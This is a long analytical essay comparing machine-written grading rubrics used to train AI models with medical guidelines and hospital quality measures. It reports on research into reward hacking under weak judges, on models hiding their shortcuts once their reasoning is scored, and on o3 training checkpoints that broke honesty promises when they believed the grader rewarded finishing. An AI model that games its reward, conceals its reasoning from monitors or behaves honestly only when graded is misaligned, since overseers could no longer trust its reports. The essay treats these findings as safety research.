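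Many doctors have to care about their quality scores. In *Improving the Quality of Quality Measurement*, Birkmeyer, Kerr and Dimick list the people who want these scores, including patients choosing a hospital, and employers and insurers deciding on contracts and pay.

A training criterion is closer to a quality measure than to a guideline, because criteria and measures both compare behaviour with a fixed rule and attach a consequence to the result. A recommendation that works well as advice can therefore fail as a criterion. This is clearest when a weak recommendation is turned into a rule. A hospital would lose points for respecting the wishes of patients who decline the treatment, and a chatbot would lose points for telling them that declining is reasonable.

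The comparison is open to two good objections. A measure covers every pneumonia patient in the country, while a criterion usually belongs to one prompt. The chest pain rubric is about a 58-year-old man with particular symptoms, so its author can allow for his circumstances, much as a doctor does when applying a guideline. In that respect a rubric is more like the marking scheme for an exam question. Doctors also know the measure and can try to improve their figures, whereas the trained model usually doesn't see its rubric.

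The first argument is unconvincing because training on one prompt changes how the model answers in general, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, and many criteria are generic anyway. *Rubric Dropout* gives the example of "well-organized", which a model can satisfy on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. The second argument is also unconvincing. A model can come to exploit a criterion without any information about it, because the algorithm reinforces any wording that happens to score well. A training criterion is like a clinical quality measure, except that a doctor can refuse to give a pointless antibiotic and accept the lower score, whereas nothing in the algorithm does that.

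### Antibiotics within four hours

The pneumonia measure had some evidence behind it. *Quality of care in elder emergency department patients with pneumonia* cites several observational studies in which patients who got antibiotics within four to eight hours were less likely to die. Observational evidence starts at low certainty on GRADE's scale, and these studies called for particular caution because the delay depends partly on the patient. *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* describes a hospital where the sickest patients, whose pneumonia was obvious, seemed to get treatment soonest. Earlier studies had linked long delays to unusual symptoms and crowded departments. A long wait may therefore be a sign of a puzzling case or an overwhelmed hospital rather than the cause of a patient's death. The same paper says there is little evidence for any specific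 time limit.

Even so, Medicare (the federal insurance programme for older people) and the Joint Commission (which accredits American hospitals) adopted a four-hour limit. From 2004 the public could compare hospitals' results.

Doctors soon objected. In 2006 Mark Metersky and colleagues warned in *Chest* that trying to meet the measure might be increasing antibiotic resistance, causing avoidable side effects and masking other illnesses, as HCPLive reported. According to HCPLive, emergency physician Jesse Pines argued that officials shouldn't expect hospitals to make a diagnosis within four hours for patients with "occult pneumonia", who can't describe what is wrong or have unusual symptoms.

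American Medical News (2008) reported a study which found that pressure to meet the measure made doctors 39% more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia. It also mentioned a study in *Chest* with similar results, and another that linked a small rural hospital's severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger, to antibiotic overuse that the measure had encouraged.

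Emergency departments probably did not all start overdiagnosing pneumonia. In a national sample of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with breathing or chest symptoms from 2001 to 2005, doctors diagnosed pneumonia about as often before public reporting as after it (10% and 11%). But the data end soon after the scores became public, and a national average can hide what happened in the hospitals under the most pressure.

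The measure's owners then extended the limit to six hours. This gave doctors more time, but the measure still penalised late antibiotics and not unnecessary ones. *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (Wachter et al., 2008) draws five lessons from the episode. Two match controls already discussed here: the people a measure scores should help to develop it, and it should be reassessed over time. A third is to minimise the financial and intellectual biases of those who develop the measure.

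The other two lessons are less familiar. One is that results from patients with a known diagnosis may not apply to patients without one. The original studies followed people who had pneumonia, but the measure influenced decisions about people who might not have it. A generator can make the same mistake if its prompt includes the correct diagnosis. It might write the criterion "recommends antibiotics", which is right given that diagnosis, even though the user has described only a cough and a fever.

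Wachter and colleagues also suggest that some measures should use a band of acceptable performance instead of a target of 100%. A hospital that treats every pneumonia patient in time may be giving antibiotics to almost every patient with a cough, so 100% can be worse than 90%. Training has no such band, because the algorithm always pushes the model toward the higher-scoring answer, even when the lower-scoring one is good enough.

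Medicare eventually dropped the timing measure, and newer proposals aim to reduce antibiotic overuse. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* describes two measures of overuse, one of them for treatment that continues beyond five days without good reason. The study tested them on records from two academic medical centres and 109 Veterans Affairs health systems, and at one hospital compared the automatic results with a review of patients' charts. Testing the measures before adopting them is sensible, but a measure of overuse also creates a temptation to stop treatment too early.

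The four-hour rule wasn't the only cause of bad diagnoses either. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, a much later study of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals, found that 12% had been diagnosed inappropriately. Pneumonia is hard to recognise, especially in older people with dementia, and the rule made diagnosis worse.

### How many measures are valid

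The pneumonia measure may have been an exception. In 2018 the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, published a review of 86 measures that Medicare used to adjust doctors' pay. *Time out* (MacLean, Kerr and Qaseem, 2018) describes the results. Reviewers rated each measure in five domains on a nine-point scale. According to the College's *Performance Measure Review*, this method tests whether a measure is evidence-based, methodologically sound and clinically meaningful.

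Reviewers at the American College of Physicians (ACP) judged 32 measures valid (37%), 30 not valid (35%) and 24 uncertain (28%). The announcement, Medical Xpress' *ACP calls for a 'time out' to assess and revise approach* (2018), says a majority were not valid, which is true only if the uncertain ones are counted as not valid. The College represents the doctors who are scored on these measures, and it began the review because they had complained. A body that represented patients or insurers might have been more lenient.

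Even if every uncertain measure turned out to be valid, more than a third of the measures that affected doctors' pay would still be invalid. People wrote those measures one at a time for a public programme, and there is no reason to assume that machine-generated criteria would be valid more often.

### Points that a better judge would refuse

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is in effect a pneumonia study for machine-written criteria. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data. They trained a small Qwen model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated criteria.

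A rising score can mean that the answers are improving, that the judge is making more mistakes in the model's favour, or that the rubric omits something important. To isolate the judge's mistakes, the researchers had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) score the same answers with the same rubrics. Any difference between the two scores must then come from the judging. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check, and calculated

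$$\text{wrongly credited share} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the judge starts crediting 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of those credits, the share of new credits rejected is 39%. Counting only new credits shows what the model is currently learning from training. The figures are probably too low, because a credit counts as rejected only if every panel member rejects it.

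| Training judge | Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's medical answers | Wrongly credited share, medicine | Wrongly credited share, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on five medical verdicts in six, and only about one verdict in ten gave undeserved credit. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new points it gave for medical answers were undeserved. Its error rate on ordinary answers poorly predicted its error rate on answers that training had selected because it scored them highly.

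The answers also got worse. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Larger Qwen models trained with the weak judge showed the same rise in undeserved credits.

The researchers sorted 53,447 of these credits by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them, which is another problem with bundled criteria. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or an answer that was only on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

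The panel consists of language models, so it may share some of the judges' blind spots, and the researchers ran each setting only once. Still, the gap between 65% and 21% is large, so a developer who saves money on the judge may end up making the model worse.

### Correct scores, worse answers

A strong judge doesn't solve the second problem, which is that the rubric leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel of three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when it was given only the question and the two answers.

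On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. They had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Models that judge without a rubric often favour long answers, so it is notable that they favoured the shorter ones here.

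The likely explanation is how the rubrics assign weight. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Physicians' criteria in HealthBench lean the same way, but less strongly (76.1% and 22.5%). Listing what a good answer mentions is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the evidence linking the weights to the outcome is correlational, since they did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

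*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), from a team with ties to ByteDance, instead attributes the problem to adding up the scores. The researchers trained Qwen models on medical rubrics from the same collection and scored them on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was based on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness was based on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. In the smaller model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

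The trained model answered one prompt, "My baby has a fever", with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they paraphrased an answer. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower it. The reward therefore gave the model an incentive to mention everything.

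Halving the length limit did not solve the problem, as appropriateness reached only 27.1. The researchers' method, ProRubric, helped more. It sorts related criteria into a few groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole list worked about as well (36.7), so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each item separately. Both appropriateness scores are still far below the untrained model's 54.1, although that model was also the worst at covering the detailed criteria.

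Somebody has to choose the groups, and the chest pain rubric shows how that choice affects the scores. If the lines about the emergency call, driving and the antacid form one group worth 12 points, and the two explanations form another worth 4, an answer that omits only the emergency call scores 4/16 (0.25), down from 0.58 when the points are simply added. But an answer that omits only the warning about driving also scores 0.25, so the score no longer distinguishes a minor omission from a deadly one. Moving the driving line to the second group separates the two answers again, giving 0.56 to the one that omits the driving warning and 0.44 to the one that omits the emergency call. Reviewers should therefore approve the grouping as well as the criteria.

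Another result suggests that the rubrics themselves may be less harmful than the way training uses them. A model trained to imitate example answers published with the same rubric collection, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 for appropriateness. It also did well on HealthBench's detailed criteria, but its scores fell on some tests outside medicine.

### Ignoring some criteria at random

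*Rubric Dropout*, the method that ignores a random selection of criteria at each step, is a milder remedy. The researchers graded their models every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. Without dropout, the larger medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak.

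Late in training, dropout raised the average score from the stronger judge by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. The large science model's score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, depending on how many criteria were ignored at each step.

The best scores during training were nearly the same with and without dropout (31.5% and 31.2% for the large medical model). A developer who stopped training when the score peaked would therefore have gained almost as much without dropout, so it is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop.

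### Scoring what a model writes about its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) looks at what happens when the reward also depends on this reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures, which come from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but features of the answers that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair count of the hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

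In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the drop. Similarly, nurses would soon report fewer errors if their hospital fined them for each one they reported.

Even a sensible criterion such as "does not take shortcuts" could have this effect if the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer. Reviewers who saw only the criterion's wording would have no reason to reject it. The reasoning has reached graders by accident at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward while Anthropic was training its Mythos model. The error also affected two earlier models, and nobody noticed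 it for a long time.

OpenAI found that its graders had also been able to read its models' reasoning in some training runs. It published evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and an outside reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The damage therefore probably depends on what the grader penalises and how often the reasoning affects the score.

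### Models that side with the grader

Nothing described so far requires the trained model to know about its grader. But a capable model may work out that a grader exists and try to get high scores from it. Such a model would behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour, so its scores would look the same as those of a model that had learned what the developer wanted.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.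 The researchers used training rather than putting the information in the prompt because a model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
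|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could be very honest or very dishonest, depending mainly on what it had learned about the grader. The tendency to follow the grader's preferences also rose during training across 14 coding tests, although the size of the trend varied between tests.

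These were unfinished models, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that customers used. The promise test also compares only two points in a single run. But the researchers found a similar pattern in another model, gpt-oss-120b. Following the grader's preferences shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 after it was trained to cheat on tests.

For medical criteria, the worry is that a model will recommend an ambulance because it predicts that a grader will check for that advice. Its advice would be right in training and in most tests, but nobody knows what it would do in a conversation where it predicted no grader, or where it was wrong about what the grader would check for.

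### What approval before training cannot catch

A careful reviewer could find some of these faults in advance. Adding up the weight on things an answer must contain takes minutes, and the editing test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* requires no training. If deleting the key advice barely changes the reward, the reviewer should reject the rubric, even if each line looks sensible.

The other faults appear only as the model changes. Approving GPT-4o-mini as a judge because of its 83% agreement would have been reasonable, but that figure couldn't cover answers that didn't exist yet. A reviewer also can't predict when exploitation will start. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a weakness, such as a bonus for self-praise, and measured how long a small model took to exploit it. Exploitation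 began between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings and never began in the other two. The model was quicker to find weaknesses that happened to coincide with good answers, and that overlap also makes them harder to spot. On HealthBench, the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 points, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the planted weakness.

Approval therefore has to cover the training run as well as the text of the criteria. Before the run, the developer and the reviewers should agree on a second judge, a set of physicians' criteria that training never uses, and a rule for when to stop. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much as the training judge, but a developer can afford to use it on a sample of answers every 20 steps. As a cheaper warning sign, Mahmoud and colleagues give the model the rubric, let it write answers,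 and check how probable those answers would be without the rubric. In all four main runs, this figure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

None of these checks would expose a model that behaves well only to score well with its grader, since it would score well with the second judge too. Detecting such a model requires an experiment like the one on o3, in which researchers change what the model has learned about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

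## Does the comparison with medicine hold?

Medicine has nothing like the o3 experiment, so its controls can't cover everything that goes wrong in training. The case for borrowing them anyway rests on five claims:

1. Clinical recommendations and training criteria both steer many decisions at once.
2. Guidelines failed mostly because of lapses in provenance, grading, review, versioning or the handling of conflicts of interest.
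3. Controls in these five areas reduce failures.
4. Machine-written criteria fail in the same ways as guidelines.
5. Controls designed for human authors also work when the author is a model.

If all five claims are true, developers should adopt the controls before machine-written criteria affect training. The argument holds up under testing, but it is weaker than the list suggests. There is least evidence for the claim that the controls reduce failures.

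### What corresponds to a recommendation

A clinical recommendation can reach thousands of doctors, whereas an evaluation criterion usually applies to one prompt, so an error in it probably does little damage. In a set of 50,000 criteria, one that rewards recommending a useless drug is only one of many influences on the model.

The danger is that a generator can repeat the same mistake across many criteria. Suppose the generator's instructions include an outdated passage, and 2% of the 50,000 criteria draw on it. Training then includes 1,000 wrong criteria that all push the model in the same direction. The 262 physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria must have made mistakes too, but they would rarely have made the same one, unless they had all relied on the same bad guideline.

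A clinical recommendation therefore corresponds to the source passage or instruction behind a whole group of criteria. This makes the comparison more useful, because a team can read the generator's prompt and check its list of sources, even though it could never read 50,000 criteria.

### What caused the failures in medicine

Lapses in the controls do more to explain why bad advice lasted than how it began. Even a careful panel without Poldermans might well have accepted the Dutch beta-blocker trials in 2009, since the Erasmus findings came two years later. The lapse was leaving the advice in force for so long after those findings. The COVID-19 antibody advice involved no lapse, because the panel reversed it after the virus changed. A lapse better explains the four-hour rule for pneumonia, since a panel that took the low certainty of the evidence seriously would have hesitated to set such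 a target.

The VITALITY project on retracted trials allows a rough estimate for one type of error. A check before publication would have caught the problem in 38% of the affected reviews, and only later monitoring could have caught it in the rest.

Well-known failures are also a biased sample. Investigators can find a retracted trial or an undisclosed payment, but a panel that honestly misjudged good evidence leaves much less to find. The well-known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often lapses are to blame. A safer conclusion is that the controls would have prevented some failures and shortened others.

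### Whether the controls reduce failures

A direct test would give many panels the same clinical questions, impose a rule on half the panels, and compare whose advice was better supported by later trials. The published audits instead score guidelines on how their developers worked, which is much easier.

Many audits use AGREE II, a tool with 23 items in six domains. *Screening for osteoporosis*, which applies both this tool and the 2011 standards, describes the method. Two appraisers rate each item from 1 to 7, and a formula converts their combined points into a percentage for each domain:

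$$\text{domain score} = \frac{\text{points given} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}} \times 100$$

If a domain has three items, two appraisers can give between 6 and 42 points. A total of 24 points becomes a score of (24 − 6)/(42 − 6), or 50%. In the osteoporosis audit, the appraisers looked only at the published guideline and its references, unless the guideline explicitly pointed to other documents. Developers can therefore raise their score by describing a sound process, and a guideline based on fabricated trials could score well in every domain.

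NEATS, the tool that Ghadimi and colleagues criticised, has a similar weakness, and researchers have used it to rate guidelines on COVID-19 drugs. *Adherence of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Pharmacologic Treatments of Hospitalized Patients* explains that NEATS has separate items for reporting the search strategy, the selection of studies, and the benefits and harms. Ghadimi and colleagues found the problem while studying whether guidelines had become more trustworthy since 2011. Thirteen years after the standards appeared, researchers were still working out how to measure whether guidelines met them. In their revised version of NEATS, Ghadimi and colleagues treated the items on financial conflicts, the selection and synthesis of studies, and the strength of recommendations as critical, but they did not formally validate it.

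Trends over time are also hard to interpret because several possible influences can change in the same years. Seto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2019), in *Quality assessment of clinical practice guidelines using the AGREE instrument in Japan*, rated 373 guidelines issued between 2000 and 2014 and related the scores to the publication of manuals on guideline development and to public interest in the quality of care. We can't tell from a rise in scores alone which influence was responsible, or whether the advice improved.

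Audits of single rules show that compliance is uneven. Some organisations, for example, broke their own limits on panel members with conflicts of interest. If guidelines developed under such a rule turned out no better than others, the reason could be that the rule is useless or that nobody enforces it.

None of these audits followed patients. Any benefit to patients also depends on whether doctors follow the advice, and Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which only about 55% to 60% of care matched the guidelines. A better recommendation would therefore have no effect on many of the patients it was written for. A model in training probably follows its criteria more consistently than doctors follow guidelines, so the presence or absence of good controls could matter more in training than in medicine.

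The best support for the controls comes from cases in which researchers applied one and the answer changed. Leaving out the badly run trials of steroids for pneumonia sharply reduced the estimated benefit, and removing retracted trials reversed the direction of the result in some meta-analyses. These cases show that checking sources and grading evidence can correct an estimate. They give much less support for rules on panel composition, public comment or expiry dates, which are justified mainly by common sense.

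### Where machine-written criteria differ

Like guidelines, machine-written criteria can repeat outdated advice, omit the patient group to which the advice applied, or claim more than the evidence supports. They also have problems that guideline panels rarely face, because training searches for answers that score well. Hospital quality measures are a closer comparison for these problems, as the pneumonia rule showed.

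Some procedures used to develop clinical guidelines are impractical for machine-generated criteria, because there are too many criteria and each may be used only briefly. Some are created and dropped within a training run, before a panel could meet, so their records have to be kept after the criteria are no longer in use.

Secrecy is a bigger difference. Outsiders exposed many of medicine's failures. Cole, Francis and their colleagues could repeat the beta-blocker analysis because the trials were public, and critics of the sepsis campaign could compare its advice with the published data. Nobody outside a company can check an unpublished rubric this way. Users noticed OpenAI's goblins because the word was so odd, but they would be less likely to notice a slight preference for one blood-thinning drug over another. Secrecy makes internal controls more necessary, but it also removes the outside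 criticism that kept some guideline panels honest.

Finally, most subjects have no trials or patient outcomes to consult. There is no measure like a death rate for testing a criterion about the structure of a legal memo or the tone of a condolence letter. GRADE is of little use for such criteria, but the developer can still record who wanted them and why.

Developers have one advantage over guideline panels because they can train two copies of a small model, one with a disputed group of criteria and one without, and compare the answers. A health system could not train two identical groups of doctors on different guidelines. The experiment would show how the criteria affect the model, but not whether patients are better off.

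### Treatment outcomes instead of guidelines

Kaul and Khurshid would have a more basic objection to the comparison. They argue that medical AI should learn from what happened to real patients, and that guidelines and doctors' opinions are poor substitutes. If they are right, careful controls on criteria derived from guidelines would preserve the wrong standard.

One of their examples is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and low potassium. She was taking five drugs and often missed doses. Her doctor realised that one of the drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. Another, furosemide, which she took for the swelling, was lowering her potassium. The doctor replaced the diltiazem with a drug better suited to her heart, reduced the furosemide and simplified the schedule. This successfully treated both her heart condition and the swelling.

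OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot designed to cite authoritative documents, gave what it called a guideline-directed answer to the same case, advising more furosemide and two additional types of drug. Two versions of ChatGPT for medical users also missed the chain of side effects. All three answers might have scored well on a rubric copied from heart failure guidelines, because guidelines rarely cover how to undo a series of earlier prescriptions.

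Another example concerns automatic checks against an official document. A 28-year-old woman had gone into hospital nine times in a year with an inflamed pancreas. Her doctors found a variant of unknown significance in the gene involved in cystic fibrosis. They gave her ivacaftor, a drug for that disease, and the attacks stopped. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question and gave Google's Gemini the drug's official label. Using the checking prompts from an existing medical test, Gemini confirmed the wrong answer, that ivacaftor would be ineffective. A label limits how a company may market a drug and doesn't cover every use that works.

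When the researchers attached the published case report, Gemini chose "effective, with low certainty". It still rejected ivacaftor for an invented patient whose illness seemed to come from alcohol, so it had not started to approve the drug for everyone. One recovery is weak evidence that a drug works, so "low certainty" is appropriate. But the case shows that a criterion can pass a source check because the source does not address the relevant point.

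Their criticism of expert agreement is more general. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged 5,105 times whether an answer was free of factual errors, and all three agreed in 3,380 cases (66.2%). Nobody checked the verdicts against anything else. If the three were right whenever they agreed, the agreement figures fit any accuracy for GPT-4.1 from 66.2% (if it was wrong in all the other cases) to 100% (if it was right in all of them). The clinicians' accuracy would be 87.6% at the low end of that range and 78.5% at the high end.

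Kaul and Khurshid also note that 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional rest on guidelines or similar documents, while 55% to 60% of actual care follows guidelines. They suspect that doctors rely on guidelines when they write criteria and use more of their own judgement with patients. They mention a study in which doctors followed guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives. However, the two percentages measure different things. A criterion can match a passage in a guideline even if its author was thinking of a patient, and doctors sometimes depart from guidelines because their knowledge is out of date or they don't know the guidelines.

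As a remedy, they want developers to train models on long-term patient records and test them on the results of completed randomised trials. Human opinion would remain the standard for qualities such as empathy. This would be a large change, because among 4,609 published evaluations of language models in medicine, they found only 16 that relied on real outcomes and that others could reuse as tests of treatment. They concede that most databases of patient records are not ready for large-scale training, that the shift may take years, and that trials have flaws, such as unusual patients and results that describe only the average.

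Their position is convincing as a criticism of guidelines, but outcome data need the same controls. The four-hour antibiotic rule and the advice that relied on the DECREASE trials were both based on outcome data. Someone still has to record where the data came from, judge how far to trust them and withdraw them if they prove false.

For many criteria, outcome data will never be available. For example, the chatbot has no record of whether the man with chest pain reached hospital. Developers could instead audit a sample of criteria about treatments by checking whether trial outcomes support them. This would catch some errors that a comparison with guidelines would miss because the guidelines contain the same errors.

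### A machine that drafts guidelines

Medicine has started to use models to develop guidelines, so there is some direct evidence on whether controls made for people also work for machines. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models search for studies, extract the data, grade the evidence and draft a recommendation. Human experts approve the question and the final recommendation. At several steps, two models work separately, and an expert settles any disagreement that the system flags.

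The researchers tested the system on 12 questions from eye guidelines by NICE. Its recommendations agreed with NICE's in 91.67% of cases, or 11 out of 12. Each question took about 162 minutes, including 47 minutes of an expert's time. They then repeated the work with a single GPT-4.1 agent at each step and no experts:

| Result | Experts and paired models | One model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies that the system included | 88.9% | 79.8% |
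| Included studies that were relevant | 84.6% | 66.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 98.0% | 85.3% |
| Certainty ratings that matched NICE's | 86.1% | 68.8% |
| Recommendations exactly consistent with NICE's | 83.3% | 50.0% |

This is unusually direct evidence that review reduces errors, because the researchers removed the review and measured what happened. But they removed the experts and the second model together, so the table can't show how much each contributed. Agreement with NICE is only a proxy for correctness, and with 12 questions, the last row amounts to four recommendations. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer model would probably need less review.

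NICE's older guidelines may also have been in the models' training data. However, on six questions from guidelines that NICE published after that data ended, the system's recommendations were all in the same direction as NICE's, so training on the answers can't explain the whole result.

The unassisted model checked for signs that researchers had concealed the order of treatments, so that doctors in the trial could not guess which one the next patient would get. It often rated a trial as low-risk because the paper contained the word "sealed", as in sealed envelopes, even though the paper omitted other necessary details. The experts noticed these omissions. A rubric reviewer needs the same skill, since a criterion can contain all the right words and still leave out the patient group.

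A control can also stop working when machines replace people. Systematic reviewers have long had two people extract data separately, on the assumption that they will seldom overlook the same number. If each misses 10% of the figures independently, both miss only 1%. If two models overlook the same 10%, their results agree and nobody gets an alert. The errors left in GUIDE's data on the eye questions were all omissions of this kind, which the system couldn't flag because it looked only for mismatches. Omissions amounted to 2% of the data on those questions but almost 19% in four other specialties. Developers who use a second model to check criteria should therefore test it on criteria with known omissions.

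### The cataract update

Lin and colleagues also updated a real recommendation. In 2017 NICE had advised against offering cataract patients multifocal lenses, which are meant to give clear vision near and far. Two cataract specialists used GUIDE to review the newer evidence, while a separate group did the same work without it. Both groups concluded that doctors should now consider the lenses.

GUIDE took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of the specialists' time, and the human group took 23 days. The 192 minutes are working time and the 23 days are calendar time, so comparing them directly overstates the gap. Still, the human group spent 138 hours on the evidence before a committee of eight met over three days.

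Fifteen eye experts, who didn't know which version was which, rated their agreement with each version on a five-point scale. The GUIDE version averaged 3.73, the human version 3.87 and the original 1.53. The difference between the two new versions was not statistically significant, but 15 raters are too few to establish that the two are equally good. The ratings also measure what eye specialists accept, and no patients took part.

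GUIDE's panel also had no patients. It consisted of the two specialists and several models playing roles, including a committee chair, a health service buyer and a patient. The 2011 standards ask for a current or former patient because someone who has had the operation may know things that the literature leaves out. A model playing a patient can repeat published complaints about glare, for example, but it has no experience of living with the lenses. The models also left costs off the list of outcomes, so the specialists had to add them. Panel composition is therefore the control that transfers worst when models replace the members.

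### Citations that lead to the right subject

*MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 AI systems without human help. Each system wrote 50 documents on different tumours. The researchers compared these with the World Health Organization's reference books on tumours, which they had broken down into 5,133 claims. The best system scored 0.631 out of 1 overall and reproduced about 45% of the claims. On average, the systems reproduced only 19.2% of claims about treatment.

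The low figure for treatment is less alarming than it looks because the books mainly describe how to identify and classify tumours, and none of the test's 20 section types covers treatment. A system could give sound treatment advice that the books don't mention. The systems included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

The citation results are more useful for anyone who plans to rely on provenance. The best system scored 0.96 for what the paper calls factual consistency. To pass, a citation had to lead to an accessible page about the same or a closely related topic, but the page didn't have to support the claim. A criterion that recommends a drug could cite a trial in which the drug failed and still pass.

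The test also scored how well each system found the sources that the reference books used:

$$\text{search score} = 0.6 \times \text{share of the original sources found} + 0.4 \times \text{quantity of sources}$$

The quantity term reaches 1 when a system cites at least as many sources as the original. A system that cited that many papers, all irrelevant, would therefore score 0.4. The best system scored 0.496, so it found between 16% and 50% of the original sources, depending on how many it cited. Together, the two scores show that a document can have working citations throughout and still miss most of the evidence that experts used. A provenance check on machine-written criteria should test whether the passage supports the claim, as the audit in Med Evidence Bench does.

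### A checklist that began as a machine's draft

The Guidelines International Network has written rules for AI as well as for conflicts of interest. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines International Network*, set out eight principles for guideline developers: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. Additionality means that using AI should bring some benefit over working without it.

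The network then turned the principles into a checklist, using ChatGPT for the first draft. Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*, report that ChatGPT proposed 149 items in February 2024. The working group deleted 117 of them, mostly because they were unrelated to using AI to develop guidelines. Some were instead about how to write guidelines on the use of AI in health care.

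The final checklist has 49 items. The group kept 13 of the model's items as they were, changed 19 and wrote 17 itself. It used a single prompt and a model that is now very old, so the proportions are weak evidence about current generators. The 17 new items still show why people who review machine-written criteria should be able to add their own. Reviewers who could only accept or reject items would have finished with 32 and no sign that a third of the checklist was missing.

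The group had planned to test the checklist on a guideline in progress but ran out of time. Instead, a member of the team that developed a hay fever guideline applied the checklist to the team's own work. The guideline met 14 of the applicable items and failed 11. One of the failures was that the developers had used AI without considering related conflicts of interest. This test shows that the checklist can find omissions, but not that fixing them improves a guideline.

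### Rules for using AI in reviews and measures

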